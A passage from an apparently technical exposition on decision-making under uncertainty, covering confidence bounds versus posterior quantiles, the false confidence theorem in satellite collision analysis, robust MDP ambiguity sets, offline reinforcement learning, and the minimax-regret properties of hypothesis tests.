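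A pessimistic rule can also go wrong because of relevant subsets. Suppose each option's rewards are spread evenly up to 5 units above and below its value, like the bubbles around the hatch, and the decision-maker has seen two rewards from each option. Subtracting 3.42 from the average of an option's two rewards gives a lower bound with 95 percent coverage. Coverage is 100 percent when the two rewards are more than 3.16 apart, but only 84 percent when they are identical.

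If option A paid 0.5 and 9.5 and option B paid 5.75 and 6.25, the lower confidence bounds are 1.58 for A and 2.58 for B, so B is the pessimistic choice. These bounds subtract the same margin from both averages, although the payoffs restrict A's value to between 4.5 and 5.5 and B's only to between 1.25 and 10.75. The margin is meant to penalise uncertainty, so it should be larger for B. With a flat prior, the 5 percent posterior quantiles are 4.55 for A and 1.73 for B, which makes A the pessimistic choice.

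Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, offered a rule of behaviour under which someone who acts as if each 95 percent interval contains the truth will be right 95 percent of the time. He did not claim that a particular interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the truth, but *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviews surveys that found this misreading common even among people with long experience.

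A frequentist can avoid the problem in this example by requiring the stated coverage at every distance between the bubbles. The flat-prior interval meets this requirement, so it is also a valid confidence interval. Morey and colleagues stress that its Bayesian interpretation depends on the prior. If the rescuers had other information about the submarine's location, the flat prior would be wrong.

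### When noisier tracking makes a collision look less likely

Satellite operators use noisy tracking data to judge whether two objects will collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine the standard calculation, which treats the true displacement between the objects at closest approach as normally distributed around its estimate. This distribution is the posterior under a flat prior. The probability of collision is then the posterior probability that the distance is less than R, the objects' combined radius.

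The table shows the results of this calculation for two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres. The tracking error is the standard deviation of the estimated displacement in each of the two relevant directions.

| Tracking error | Probability of collision, estimated miss of 25 m | Highest probability any data could give |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.001% | 39% |
| 8 m | 0.2% | 18% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% | 4.0% |
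| 50 m | 0.44% | 0.50% |
| 100 m | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 800 m | 0.002% | 0.002% |

As tracking gets worse, the probability of collision first rises, because a collision becomes more consistent with the estimate. It then falls, because the posterior spreads over a growing area while the collision zone stays the same size. Aerospace researchers call this decrease "probability dilution".

The last column assumes that the estimate predicts a direct hit, so the computed probability of collision is 1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)), where S is the tracking error. With an error of 50 metres, the operator will always compute at least a 99.5 percent probability of safe passage, even if the objects are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that errors are usually in the hundreds of metres.

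They trace the problem to the kind of uncertainty involved. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite off a collision course in a random direction, a stronger push really would make a collision less likely. Worse tracking, however, changes only what the operator knows about the satellite's path.

Operators can compensate by acting on small probabilities. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.044 percent as high risk. For objects of this size on a head-on course, Balch and colleagues' figures imply that this threshold flags 91 percent of collisions when the error is 50 metres and 65 percent when it is 100 metres. Above about 170 metres it flags none, because the computed probability cannot exceed the threshold whatever the data are.

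### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that every continuous posterior with a bounded density has a version of this problem. Choose any true parameter value θ and any two numbers α and p between 0 and 1. Then there is a set A of parameter values that does not contain θ and for which

P( the posterior probability of A is at least 1 − α | θ ) ≥ p.

By the false confidence theorem, some false claim will almost always receive a high posterior probability. The proof chooses a neighbourhood around the true value so small that the posterior can give it hardly any probability, so the false claim that the value lies outside it gets a high one. Suppose there is one normal measurement with a standard deviation of 1, a flat prior and a true value of 0. The claim that the value is more than 0.01 away from 0 is false, but its posterior probability is at least 99.2 percent whatever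 the measurement. More data would make this claim less probable, but a smaller neighbourhood would then give another false claim with a high posterior probability. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem (2018)* points out that the theorem also covers other probability distributions that statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a fixed quantity.

The theorem alone is weak evidence against posterior quantiles, because no one would base a decision on that claim about 0.01. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, accepts that proving such claims exist is not enough and asks which claims are affected. A pessimistic rule relies only on one-sided claims that an option's value is above some number. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the low posterior quantile is also a lower confidence bound, so false confidence does not affect these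 claims.

The satellite problem also involves a one-sided claim, that the distance is greater than R, but the flat prior fails there. The prior is flat over positions in a plane, which has much more area far from a point than near it, so it favours large distances. The measured distance is also too long on average, because noise adds 2S² to its expected square. Correcting for the noise would mean subtracting 2S² from the squared measurement, but the posterior mean of the squared distance adds another 2S² instead.

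*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) gives an example in which a low posterior quantile exceeds the true value. Two satellites collide if the distance between them is less than 2. The true distance is 1.99, the measured distance is 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5. The 5 percent posterior quantile is 2.01, which is above the collision threshold, so an operator who required a 95 percent probability of safe passage would let the satellites collide.

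### Replies to the false confidence argument

Cunen and colleagues respond by replacing the posterior with a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence bounds for a quantity at every level into one curve. They derive it from how the measured distance varies over repeated datasets. In their example, the confidence in a collision is 22 percent, whereas the posterior probability is 5 percent. In simulations with the same true distance, at which the satellites barely collide, the confidence in safe passage exceeded 95 percent in only about 5 percent of datasets at every noise level.

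Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, object that confidence distributions can also give false confidence. When the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution tends to put high confidence in the false claim that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they agree that confidence distributions are reliable for one-sided claims and that satellite navigators need only those. A lower confidence bound makes a one-sided claim, so their objection does not count against using one in a pessimistic rule.

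A Bayesian can reply that the flat prior causes the problem. If the prior matched how often real encounters produce each displacement, about one in a thousand encounters with a computed collision probability of 0.1 percent would end in a collision. Poor tracking would still produce low probabilities, but they would be accurate on average, because most objects that pass at an uncertain distance do miss. Balch and colleagues concede in a footnote that one could treat a posterior based on such a prior as a real frequency. An operator who ignored every low probability would still overlook the few encounters that end in a collision. Cunen and colleagues note that experienced analysts already use the calculation to flag dangerous encounters, not to certify safe ones.

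Under the rule Balch and colleagues propose, the operator draws a 99.9 percent confidence ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and moves a satellite whenever the two ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. If the tracking model is correct and the manoeuvres work, this caps the collision rate at 0.227 percent of encounters, even if every encounter is on a collision course. However, poor tracking produces large ellipsoids and many unnecessary manoeuvres, unless the operator has time to collect more data.

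The ellipsoid rule treats ignorance differently from a posterior. When the ellipsoids overlap, the operator has no confidence in either safe passage or a collision. With a posterior, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so a low probability of collision means a high probability of safe passage.

### The prior behind a minimax rule

Some frequentist decision rules have no explicit prior but still lead to the same decisions as a Bayesian rule with some prior. For each possible truth, a decision rule has an average regret over the datasets that truth could produce. A minimax-regret rule, for example, makes the largest of these averages as small as possible.

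To find minimax regret rules, theorists often imagine a game in which the decision-maker picks a rule and an opponent called Nature picks a probability distribution over truths to make regret as large as possible. Nature's equilibrium choice is called a least favourable prior. The minimax rule is a best response to this prior, so it is the optimal Bayesian rule for it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) points out that, for almost every dataset the prior allows, the minimax rule therefore picks the option with the highest expected value under the posterior of the least favourable prior, even though the decision-maker may find that posterior impossible to believe.

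Their main example is a trial in which a coin toss assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment. Jörg Stoye derived a minimax-regret rule for this design in 2009. The rule adds the successes on the new treatment to the failures on the old one and picks the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of patients. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, just under half of 1,100, so the rule picks the old treatment even though its recovery rate is 55 percent and the new treatment's is 99 percent.

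Lim and Park prove that in this trial every least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, so no data can change that difference. The observed difference is 44 points with a standard error of about 2, so the posterior includes only differences more than 20 standard errors from the estimate. In Stoye's version of the prior, the two rates are either 51.15 and 48.85 percent or the reverse, with equal probability. Each patient's result then shifts the odds only slightly, and the posterior probability that the old treatment is better is 52 percent given the full dataset.

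This dataset is extreme, since a fair coin would almost never assign 1,000 patients to one treatment and 100 to the other. Such datasets contribute almost nothing to the average regret that the rule controls, so it can handle them badly. But Lim and Park also found milder conflicts in a real experiment in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men accepted, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. A one-sided test favours giving the information (p = 0.041), but the minimax-regret rule withholds it. Lim and Park searched many overlapping subgroups, so this p-value is not strong evidence that the information worked, but the example does show that the two rules can disagree on ordinary data.

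Lim and Park accept that the least favourable prior need not represent the decision-maker's beliefs, as a defender of minimax regret could argue. They use it as a diagnostic. If the only priors that justify an action are absurd in light of the data, the decision-maker will want to abandon the rule. They call a criterion dynamically consistent if the action it prescribes in advance still looks best after the data arrive. A regulator bound by a published rule might have to follow an inconsistent criterion, but most decision-makers have no such commitment.

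### Taking the worst case after the data arrive

Lim and Park propose criteria that are dynamically consistent by design. The decision-maker needs a probability distribution over datasets, μ, and for each dataset z a set Q(z) of beliefs about the truth that will seem reasonable after seeing z. In the version based on value, the best rule maximises

E_μ[ min over π in Q(z) of E_π(value of the option chosen at z) ].

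The worst case is taken inside the average, so the decision-maker evaluates it separately for each dataset. If every rule is available, the decision-maker can choose the best option at z without specifying μ.

Instead of being obtained by updating a prior, Q(z) can contain every belief that assigns probability 1 to a confidence region. An option's worst case is then its lowest value in that region. If the region is a separate interval for each option, the criterion picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the pessimistic rule. In the trial of 1,100 patients, the lower Hoeffding bounds with joint 95 percent coverage are 0.51 for the old treatment and 0.85 for the new one, so the rule picks the new treatment. Lim and Park also define a regret version, which in their applications never rejects a treatment that would pass a one-sided test.

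The value version follows from three axioms. First, the decision-maker maximises expected utility when payoffs depend only on which dataset appears. Second, how the decision-maker compares options given one dataset does not depend on what they would do given another. Third, once the dataset is known, the decision-maker judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of beliefs.

These axioms justify taking the worst case over a set but do not determine which set to use. A decision-maker could use the half-metre span between two bubbles as Q(z) and be dynamically consistent while ignoring most of the places the hatch could be. Dynamic consistency therefore does not solve the problem of relevant subsets, and the confidence region must also be reasonable for the observed dataset.

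### One irreversible choice or many repeated ones

The problems of relevant subsets and incredible priors matter most for a single irreversible choice. The rescuers can drop the line only once, so no later success can make up for missing the hatch. All four intervals have the same midpoint, so the rescuers would aim at the same place whichever one they used, but their choice of interval could change whether they waited for a third bubble. If they judged precision by the span between the bubbles, they would wait when the span was 9 metres, even though the hatch would be within half a metre of the midpoint. They would drop the line when the span was half a metre, even though the chance of the hatch being within half a metre of the midpoint would be only about 11 percent.

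False confidence matters most for a rule that will be used many times. If a satellite operator's rule misses 35 percent of head-on collisions, the operator will eventually see the losses over many encounters, however sensible each posterior looked. Coverage limits this error rate even when the encounters differ from one another, whereas a posterior needs a prior that fits the whole series to do the same.

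Coverage over repeated use protects only someone who acts on the bound in every dataset. If a rescue service dropped its line only when the bubbles were less than half a metre apart, the hatch would lie between them less than 3 percent of the time, even though the method's overall coverage is 50 percent. False confidence can also ruin a single decision if the prior was chosen only for convenience, as with the flat prior for the two satellites.

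The coverage guarantee of a lower confidence bound applies over repeated rounds of collecting data and choosing an option, not over repeated uses of the chosen option. A health service that picks a treatment from one completed trial and gives it to 10,000 patients has made one choice, so if the bound was too high, it was too high for all of them.

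## Ambiguity sets built from confidence regions and from posteriors

When an option is a multi-step policy, its value depends on where each action leads. The data may contain no record of anyone following that policy, so the decision-maker has to bound its value using a model of the environment. A common method is to gather every plausible model into an ambiguity set and compute the policy's value under the worst of them. The set can be a frequentist confidence region or be built from a Bayesian posterior. The analyst must also decide whether the set should give a valid bound for every possible prediction or only for the one the decision uses. In several of the examples below, this choice changes the bound more than the prior does.

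### The robust Bellman update

A Markov decision process has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) and leads to a new state, drawn according to transition probabilities. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's value function v gives the average total discounted reward the policy earns starting from each state. When the transition probabilities are known, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state.

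In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are unknown, and each state and action has an ambiguity set P(s,a) of candidate lists. The robust Bellman update uses the candidate that gives the lowest average next value:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ·p·v ],

where p·v is the average of v over next states when their probabilities are p. Repeating the update from any starting point leads to a single robust value function.

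This update assumes rectangular sets, in which the worst case for one state and action does not depend on the worst case for any other. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) note in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that robust problems are NP-hard in general but tractable for many kinds of rectangular set.

Rectangular sets make the bound more pessimistic. Suppose a task succeeds only if ten steps in a row succeed, and the posterior for each step's success rate is independent and roughly normal, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.03. The 5 percent posterior quantile of the task's success rate is about 0.29. A rectangular calculation that divides the 5 percent among the ten steps uses a rate of 0.82 for each, which gives 0.14 for the task. This calculation assumes all ten estimates are too high at once, which is very unlikely if their errors are independent.

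Petrik and Russell prove a lemma showing that a check on single steps is enough to establish that a policy's bound is safe. Let v̂ be the policy's robust value function and v its true one. If, in every state, the worst-case average of v̂ over next states is at most its true average, then v̂ is at most v everywhere. This holds because the difference v̂ − v in any state is at most γ times its average over the next states. The largest difference is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it cannot be positive. The lemma requires the inequality only for v̂, and one of their three constructions uses this.

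### Three ways to build the set

The first construction is a frequentist confidence region. It contains every list of probabilities within a fixed L1 distance of the observed frequencies, where the L1 distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. That sum is twice the largest disagreement between the lists about the probability of any group of states. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each group, and there are 2^S groups. Dividing δ among all groups, states and actions gives the radius

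√( (2/n)·ln(SA·2^S/δ) ),

where n is the number of observed transitions from that state and action.

The factor of 2^S makes the squared radius grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 50 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, a radius of 0.1 requires about 8,600 observations of every state and action. If the analyst already knows how the states rank in value, a factor of S can replace 2^S, because only S groups of states can then affect the worst case. Petrik and Russell introduce this smaller set to find out how much of the pessimism comes from the inequality.

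The second construction, BCI (for Bayesian credible interval), is a ball around the posterior mean. Its radius is the smallest that keeps the posterior probability of the true list lying outside the ball below δ/(SA). To estimate the radius, the analyst draws many lists from the posterior, measures their distances from the mean and takes the 1 − δ/(SA) quantile of those distances. This works for any prior a computer can sample from, and the analyst doesn't have to derive a new inequality for each shape of set.

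The third construction is RSVF, short for "robustification with sensible value functions". For a given value function v, let g(v) be the posterior quantile of p·v at level δ/(SA). An ambiguity set is safe for v if it contains a list with p·v at or below g(v), because the worst case over the set is then no higher than g(v). RSVF starts with a few value functions and builds the smallest L1 ball that is safe for all of them. It then solves the robust problem and checks whether the ball is also safe for the resulting value function. If not, RSVF adds that function and repeats. The loop may never end, so the algorithm can fall back on BCI balls after a set number of rounds.

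An ambiguity set can give a safe bound without containing the true transition probabilities. For example, when only one value function matters, the RSVF ball shrinks to a single point. Under a continuous posterior, that point has zero probability of equaling the true transition probabilities, but the bound it gives is still correct with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA).

### One inequality under two conditions

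Petrik and Russell prove parallel guarantees for the Hoeffding and BCI sets. Writing v̂ for the robust value function of a policy and v for its true one, they show that

P( v̂ ≤ v for every policy | true model ) ≥ 1 − δ for the Hoeffding set, and

P( v̂ ≤ v for every policy | data ) ≥ 1 − δ for the BCI set.

Both lines have the same event inside the brackets and differ only in the conditioning, as do the bounds on a single option. The first line holds for any transition probabilities, while the second depends on the prior.

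The frequentist guarantee has to cover many policies at once because the analyst uses the data to choose one. Suppose ten policies are equally good and the analyst has an independent, normally distributed estimate of each. Each 95 percent lower bound exceeds its policy's true value in 5 percent of datasets, but the highest of the ten bounds does so in about 40 percent.

RSVF guarantees only the return of the policy it selects, because a Bayesian does not need to cover all policies at once, just as posterior quantiles need no widening when there are k separate options. This advantage again depends on the prior. With flat, independent priors, the ten posterior quantiles equal the ten confidence bounds. When the policies are equally good, the highest quantile therefore still exceeds the true return in 40 percent of datasets, although the posterior assigns this error a probability of only 5 percent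 every time.

### A three-state example

Petrik and Russell illustrate their sets with three states and one action. In ten observed transitions from the first state, the process moved to state 1 three times, to state 2 twice and to state 3 five times. The prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which is uniform over all probability distributions on the three states, and δ is 0.1. Suppose state 3 has a value of 1 and the others 0, so that the expected next value is the probability of reaching state 3.

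The Hoeffding radius is √(0.2·ln 240) = 1.05. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) shows that an L1 ball lowers the expected next value by at most half its radius times the gap between the highest and lowest values. Here that limit is 0.52, which exceeds the observed frequency of 0.5, so the bound falls to 0. This is the same bound the decision-maker would have with no data, although five of the ten observed transitions went to state 3.

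The posterior is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), so the probability of reaching state 3 has mean 0.46 and standard deviation 0.133. Dividing δ by SA = 3 leaves an error probability of 3.3 percent, which corresponds to 1.83 standard deviations. A normal approximation gives a posterior quantile of 0.46 − 1.83 × 0.133, or about 0.22, and the exact quantile is also about 0.22.

These two bounds differ in more than the use of a prior. The table adds three intermediate bounds, all at the same error probability.

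| Method | What it protects | Lower bound on the chance of state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding ball, radius 1.05 | All value functions | 0 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for state 3 alone | This value function | 0.09 |
| Exact binomial bound for state 3 alone | This value function | 0.20 |
| BCI ball, radius about 0.62 | All value functions | 0.15 |
| Posterior quantile, as in RSVF | This value function | 0.22 |

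Protecting one value function instead of all of them reduces the Hoeffding margin from 0.52 to 0.41 and raises the bound from 0 to 0.09. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial calculation raises the bound by another 0.11, to 0.20. The prior adds only the last 0.02. In this example, it adds one notional transition to state 3 and one to another state compared with the exact bound. Protecting all value functions lowers the Bayesian bound from 0.22 to 0.15, below the exact frequentist bound of 0.20 for state 3 alone.

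The frequentist bounds for state 3 alone are valid only if the analyst chose the value function before seeing the data. In a longer problem the value function depends on the data, so a frequentist who wants to avoid the 2^S term needs another way to account for that dependence.

A stronger prior would contribute more. If the analyst had 100 earlier transitions from a comparable system, in the same proportions, the posterior quantile would be about 0.41. No improvement in a concentration inequality could achieve this with only ten observations, but the result would depend on the two systems being alike.

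### Results from simulated problems

Petrik and Russell's first experiment has a single action leading to one of five states, with known values from 1 to 5. They set δ to 0.05 and averaged over 200 simulated datasets of each size. With a uniform prior, BCI gave tighter bounds than the Hoeffding sets, and RSVF gave tighter bounds than BCI. The guarantee allows the bounds to exceed the true value 5 percent of the time. RSVF bounds did so in about 5 percent of cases, while the Hoeffding and BCI bounds never did.

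Petrik and Russell drew the true transition probabilities from the prior that the Bayesian methods used, so this success rate does not show what happens under a wrong prior. That choice favours the Bayesian methods, as with uniform priors in small evaluations of language models.

*Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) tests the methods on two full decision problems, and every robust method was too cautious in both. The first is RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river. With an uninformative prior, BCI was only slightly better than the Hoeffding sets, while RSVF was clearly better than BCI. In the second, a land manager decides when to treat a growing population of an invasive species, and an informative prior describes how the population grows. BCI made good use of this prior, but RSVF's bounds were still tighter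 by almost a factor of two. No robust method had any violations in either problem, so even RSVF's bounds could have been tighter. Russel and Petrik attribute this to the division of δ across states, the approximate way RSVF builds each set, and rectangularity, the same assumption that lowered the bound in the ten-step task.

Russel and colleagues tested how much the shape of an ambiguity set matters. They gave larger weights to states whose estimated values were far from the middle of the range, so the set allowed less error in those states' probabilities. They also compared L1 balls with L∞ balls, which limit the largest difference in any one probability. The table gives the guaranteed returns in RiverSwim at 95 percent confidence, with 100 observations of each state and action.

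| Set | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the value function |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball from the posterior | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| L∞ ball from the posterior | 2,210 | 17,943 |
| L1 ball from Hoeffding's inequality | 490 | 655 |
| L∞ ball from Hoeffding's inequality | 490 | 7,156 |

With equal weights, the posterior L1 ball guarantees more than four times as much as either Hoeffding ball. But a Hoeffding ball with fitted weights guarantees three times as much as the equal-weight posterior ball. Choosing the shape well can therefore improve the guarantee more than using a posterior, though the best results use both. The theorems behind the Hoeffding sets assume fixed weights, so an analyst who fitted them to the same data would need a further correction.

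### How much larger a region is than it needs to be

A theorem that Vishal Gupta proved in 2015 for a related class of optimisation problems gives a general measure of this excess. Lobo and colleagues adapt it to Markov decision processes. They compare any set that contains the true list with posterior probability 1 − α to the smaller set that suffices when each value function needs protection only separately. With plenty of data, there is always some direction in which the first set extends at least

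√(χ²(S−1, 1−α)) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

times as far as the second. The numerator is the square root of the 1 − α quantile of a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, and the denominator is the matching quantile of a standard normal variable, which is 1.645 for α = 0.05. At that level the ratio is 1.5 for three states, 2.5 for ten and 5.0 for fifty, and it grows in proportion to √S.

The ratio grows because a region has to allow for errors in every direction at once, while a bound on p·v for one v needs to allow only for the error in that direction. In many dimensions, the total distance between the true list and the estimate is almost always large, even though the error in any one direction is usually modest.

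The result concerns large samples, where the prior no longer matters and posterior regions approximate confidence regions. The √S therefore comes from using a region at all, and it also applies to a Bayesian who builds one. A Bayesian can avoid it by taking a posterior quantile for the value function in use, but a frequentist can avoid it only for a value function that does not depend on the data.

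### Optimising the posterior quantile directly

An analyst can also skip the ambiguity set and define the best policy through its posterior quantile. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor developed this approach, known as the percentile criterion. It chooses a policy π and a number y to make y as large as possible, subject to

P( value of π ≥ y | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a fixed policy, the largest such y is the posterior quantile of the policy's value, so this criterion applies the Bayesian pessimistic rule to whole policies. Whether a Bayesian should maximise that quantile or control high-confidence Bayesian regret is a separate question. Finding the policy with the highest quantile is NP-hard, and the robust methods above maximise a lower bound on the quantile instead.

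Lobo and colleagues compute a tighter lower bound. For each state and action, they compute the δ/S posterior quantile of r + γ·p·v, using the current v, and then pick the action with the highest quantile in each state. This requires only samples from the posterior.

An example from Lobo and colleagues shows how an L1 ball can give a bound far below the posterior quantile. From a single state, the process moves to one of three end states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior for the probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). With δ = 0.2, an L1 ball built from 100 posterior samples has a radius of 0.277 and gives a bound of 0.025, while the exact posterior quantile of the reward is 0.15. (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17, probably because they estimated it from samples.) Most of the posterior uncertainty is about how the probability is split between the first two end states, which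 hardly affects the value because their rewards are equal. This uncertainty still enlarges the ball, and the worst case uses the larger radius to make the bad state more likely.

The larger experiments used δ = 0.05 and scored each policy by the 5th percentile of its return over a separate set of models sampled from the posterior.

| Task | Quantile updates | Posterior L1 ball | Posterior L1 ball, fitted weights | Hoeffding ball |
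|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 5 states | 68.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 51.5 |
| Inventory, 30 states | 458 | 370 | 454 | 0 |
| Pest control, 50 states | −4,577 | −6,013 | −5,408 | −9,127 |

The gain over an unweighted posterior ball is negligible with five states and large with thirty or fifty, roughly as expected from the √S result. Fitted weights recover nearly all of the gain in the inventory task but less than half in pest control. The Hoeffding ball's poor scores are harder to interpret because the score is itself a posterior quantile, so it favors methods that use the same posterior and does not measure protection against a wrong prior.

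The quantile updates still split δ across states and treat each state separately. In the ten-step task they would therefore give 0.14, the same as the rectangular calculation, while the percentile criterion gives 0.29. Lobo and colleagues prove that the gap between their bound and the best achievable quantile shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

### When the width depends on an unknown coverage coefficient

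All the sets above need counts or posteriors for each state and action. If the state is a patient's full medical record, almost every state occurs once, and the analyst has to estimate the value function by fitting it from a class F of candidate functions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, review the frequentist theory for this case. For one standard estimator, the error in a policy's estimated value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

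(V/(1 − γ))·√( C·ln(|F|/δ)/n ).

V is the largest possible total reward, |F| is the number of candidate functions, and n is the number of recorded transitions. C is the policy's coverage coefficient, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

When each option is a single action with no later steps, the analyst knows C. An option with n_i of the n observations has C = n/n_i, so √(C/n) equals 1/√n_i and the margin is the familiar β/√n_i. In a longer problem, how often a policy visits a state depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose a dangerous state makes up 1 percent of the data. A policy that spends 1 percent of its time there has a ratio of 1 for that state. If it spends 40 percent of its time there, the ratio is 40 and the margin must be more than six times as wide. When the data contain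 little information about which actions lead to that state, the analyst cannot tell which margin is right. Subtracting the error bound from the estimate is therefore not a usable rule, as Jiang and Xie point out.

Importance sampling avoids the unknown coefficient by reweighting whole recorded sequences according to how likely the new policy was to take the same actions. The weights depend only on the two policies, which the analyst may know, but the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the logged policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, a new policy that chooses deterministically matches a recorded sequence about once in a million.

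Jiang and Xie describe another lower bound that the analyst can compute without C. The analyst keeps every function in F that is nearly consistent with the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions, and takes the lowest value that any of them gives the policy. In the version for models, the analyst keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and these models form an ambiguity set without the rectangular restriction. If F contains the policy's true value function, the bound is at or below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. However, the theory's limit on the gap between them is proportional to √C. The analyst gets a valid bound but doesn't learn how much poor coverage lowers it and how much a bad policy does.

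If rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features, the analyst can compute the margin for each state and action directly from how thoroughly the data cover its features. A common heuristic for neural networks applies the same formula to the features in the network's last layer, but the guarantee no longer holds.

A posterior over transition probabilities avoids the need for the unknown coefficient, because each sampled model implies its own frequency of visits and its own value for the policy. The spread of those values, and therefore their low quantile, is well defined for any dataset. But in parts of the environment that the data barely cover, the spread comes mostly from the prior. If the analyst replaces the posterior with a few learned models, the spread depends on how much those models happen to disagree there.

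## What minimax regret says about lower confidence bounds

A decision-maker who acts only on a lower confidence bound will rarely adopt a bad option but may turn down many good ones. Regret includes the loss from turning down good options, which coverage does not measure. The usual 95 percent bound is hard to defend in terms of regret when there is one new option to adopt or refuse. When there are many options, whether the bound is defensible depends on which of them the data cover.

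### Adopting or refusing one option

Suppose a decision-maker can adopt a new option of unknown value μ or keep a default worth 0. The data give an estimate x and a confidence interval from x − c to x + c. The decision-maker can judge each choice by its lowest value or its highest regret over this interval, and the two criteria often lead to different decisions.

Maximin, the pessimistic rule, selects the option with the highest worst-case value. Adopting is worth at least x − c and refusing is worth 0, so maximin selects adopting only if x − c is positive.

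Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Adopting causes a regret of −μ if μ is negative, so its worst case over the interval from x − c to x + c is c − x, or zero if c − x is negative. Refusing causes a regret of μ if μ is positive, so its worst case is x + c, or zero if x + c is negative. Adopting has the smaller worst case exactly when x is positive. The width of the interval cancels out, so the decision is the same at every confidence level. Lim and Park derive this rule for a choice between two treatments, where it means giving the treatment with the higher observed average.

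If x and the standard error are both 1, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96. A decision-maker using maximin refuses the option to avoid a possible loss of 0.96, while one using minimax regret adopts it because refusing could forgo a larger gain of 2.96.

The confidence level matters again if the decision-maker can randomise or treat only part of a population. For an interval from l to u that includes 0, adopting with probability a has a worst-case regret of a·|l| or (1 − a)·u, whichever is larger. This worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at a = u/(u + |l|). In the example, a is 76 percent with a 95 percent interval and 69 percent with a 99 percent interval.

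Maximin is far more cautious if the decision-maker applies it before seeing any data. For a given true μ, a rule's average value is μ times its probability of adopting. With normal noise, any rule that sometimes adopts has a negative average at some negative μ, whereas never adopting always gives 0. Maximin therefore never adopts, whatever the data. Leonard Savage made this objection in 1951, in a passage quoted in lecture slides from cemmap, a British centre for econometrics. He called the criterion "ultra-pessimistic" and proposed minimax regret instead. His objection does not apply to the pessimistic rule, because that rule takes the worst case only over values that remain plausible given the data.

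### The worst-case regret of a 5 percent test

A decision-maker can also apply minimax regret before seeing the data, by comparing the average regret of whole rules. Let x be normal with mean μ and standard error 1, and let the rule adopt if x is above a threshold t. If the true value is h above 0, the rule wrongly refuses with probability Φ(t − h), so its average regret is

h·Φ(t − h).

If the true value is h below 0, the average regret is h·Φ(−t − h). As h grows, mistakes become less likely but each one causes more regret, so the average regret is largest at an intermediate value of h.

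A threshold of 0 means following the estimate. The maximum expected regret is then 0.17 for both wrongful adoption and wrongful refusal. It occurs at h = 0.75, where the rule makes the wrong choice 23 percent of the time. A threshold of 1.645 means adopting only if the 95 percent lower bound is positive, which is the same as a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Expected regret from wrongful adoption is then at most 0.008, but expected regret from wrongful refusal can reach 0.84, because an option worth 1.45 standard errors fails the test 58 percent of the time. The test's maximum expected regret is about five times that of following the estimate.

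*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains that, in a state where one treatment is better, regret is the probability of choosing the other treatment times the welfare lost by choosing it. A conventional test limits one of the two error probabilities and ignores the size of the losses.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports calculations by Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov for a trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments. The largest regret, measured in success rate, is 0.01 for following the estimate and 0.05 for following a 5 percent test. The test's regret is largest when the true difference in success rates is about 0.08, where it leads to the worse treatment about 60 percent of the time. The normal formula gives nearly the same numbers, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.059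 when both rates are near one half.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, asks how much more a decision-maker would have to dislike wrongful adoption than wrongful refusal for a strict test to be the right rule. Suppose regret from wrongful adoption counts K times as much as regret from wrongful refusal. With normal data, some threshold rule does at least as well as any other rule, so only threshold rules need to be considered. Raising the threshold lowers the maximum regret from wrongful adoption and raises the maximum regret from wrongful refusal, so the larger of the two, after weighting, is smallest where K times the first equals the second. The table gives the results for a standard error of 1.

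| Weight K on wrongful adoption | Threshold | Equivalent test level | Worst regret, wrongly adopting | Worst regret, wrongly refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
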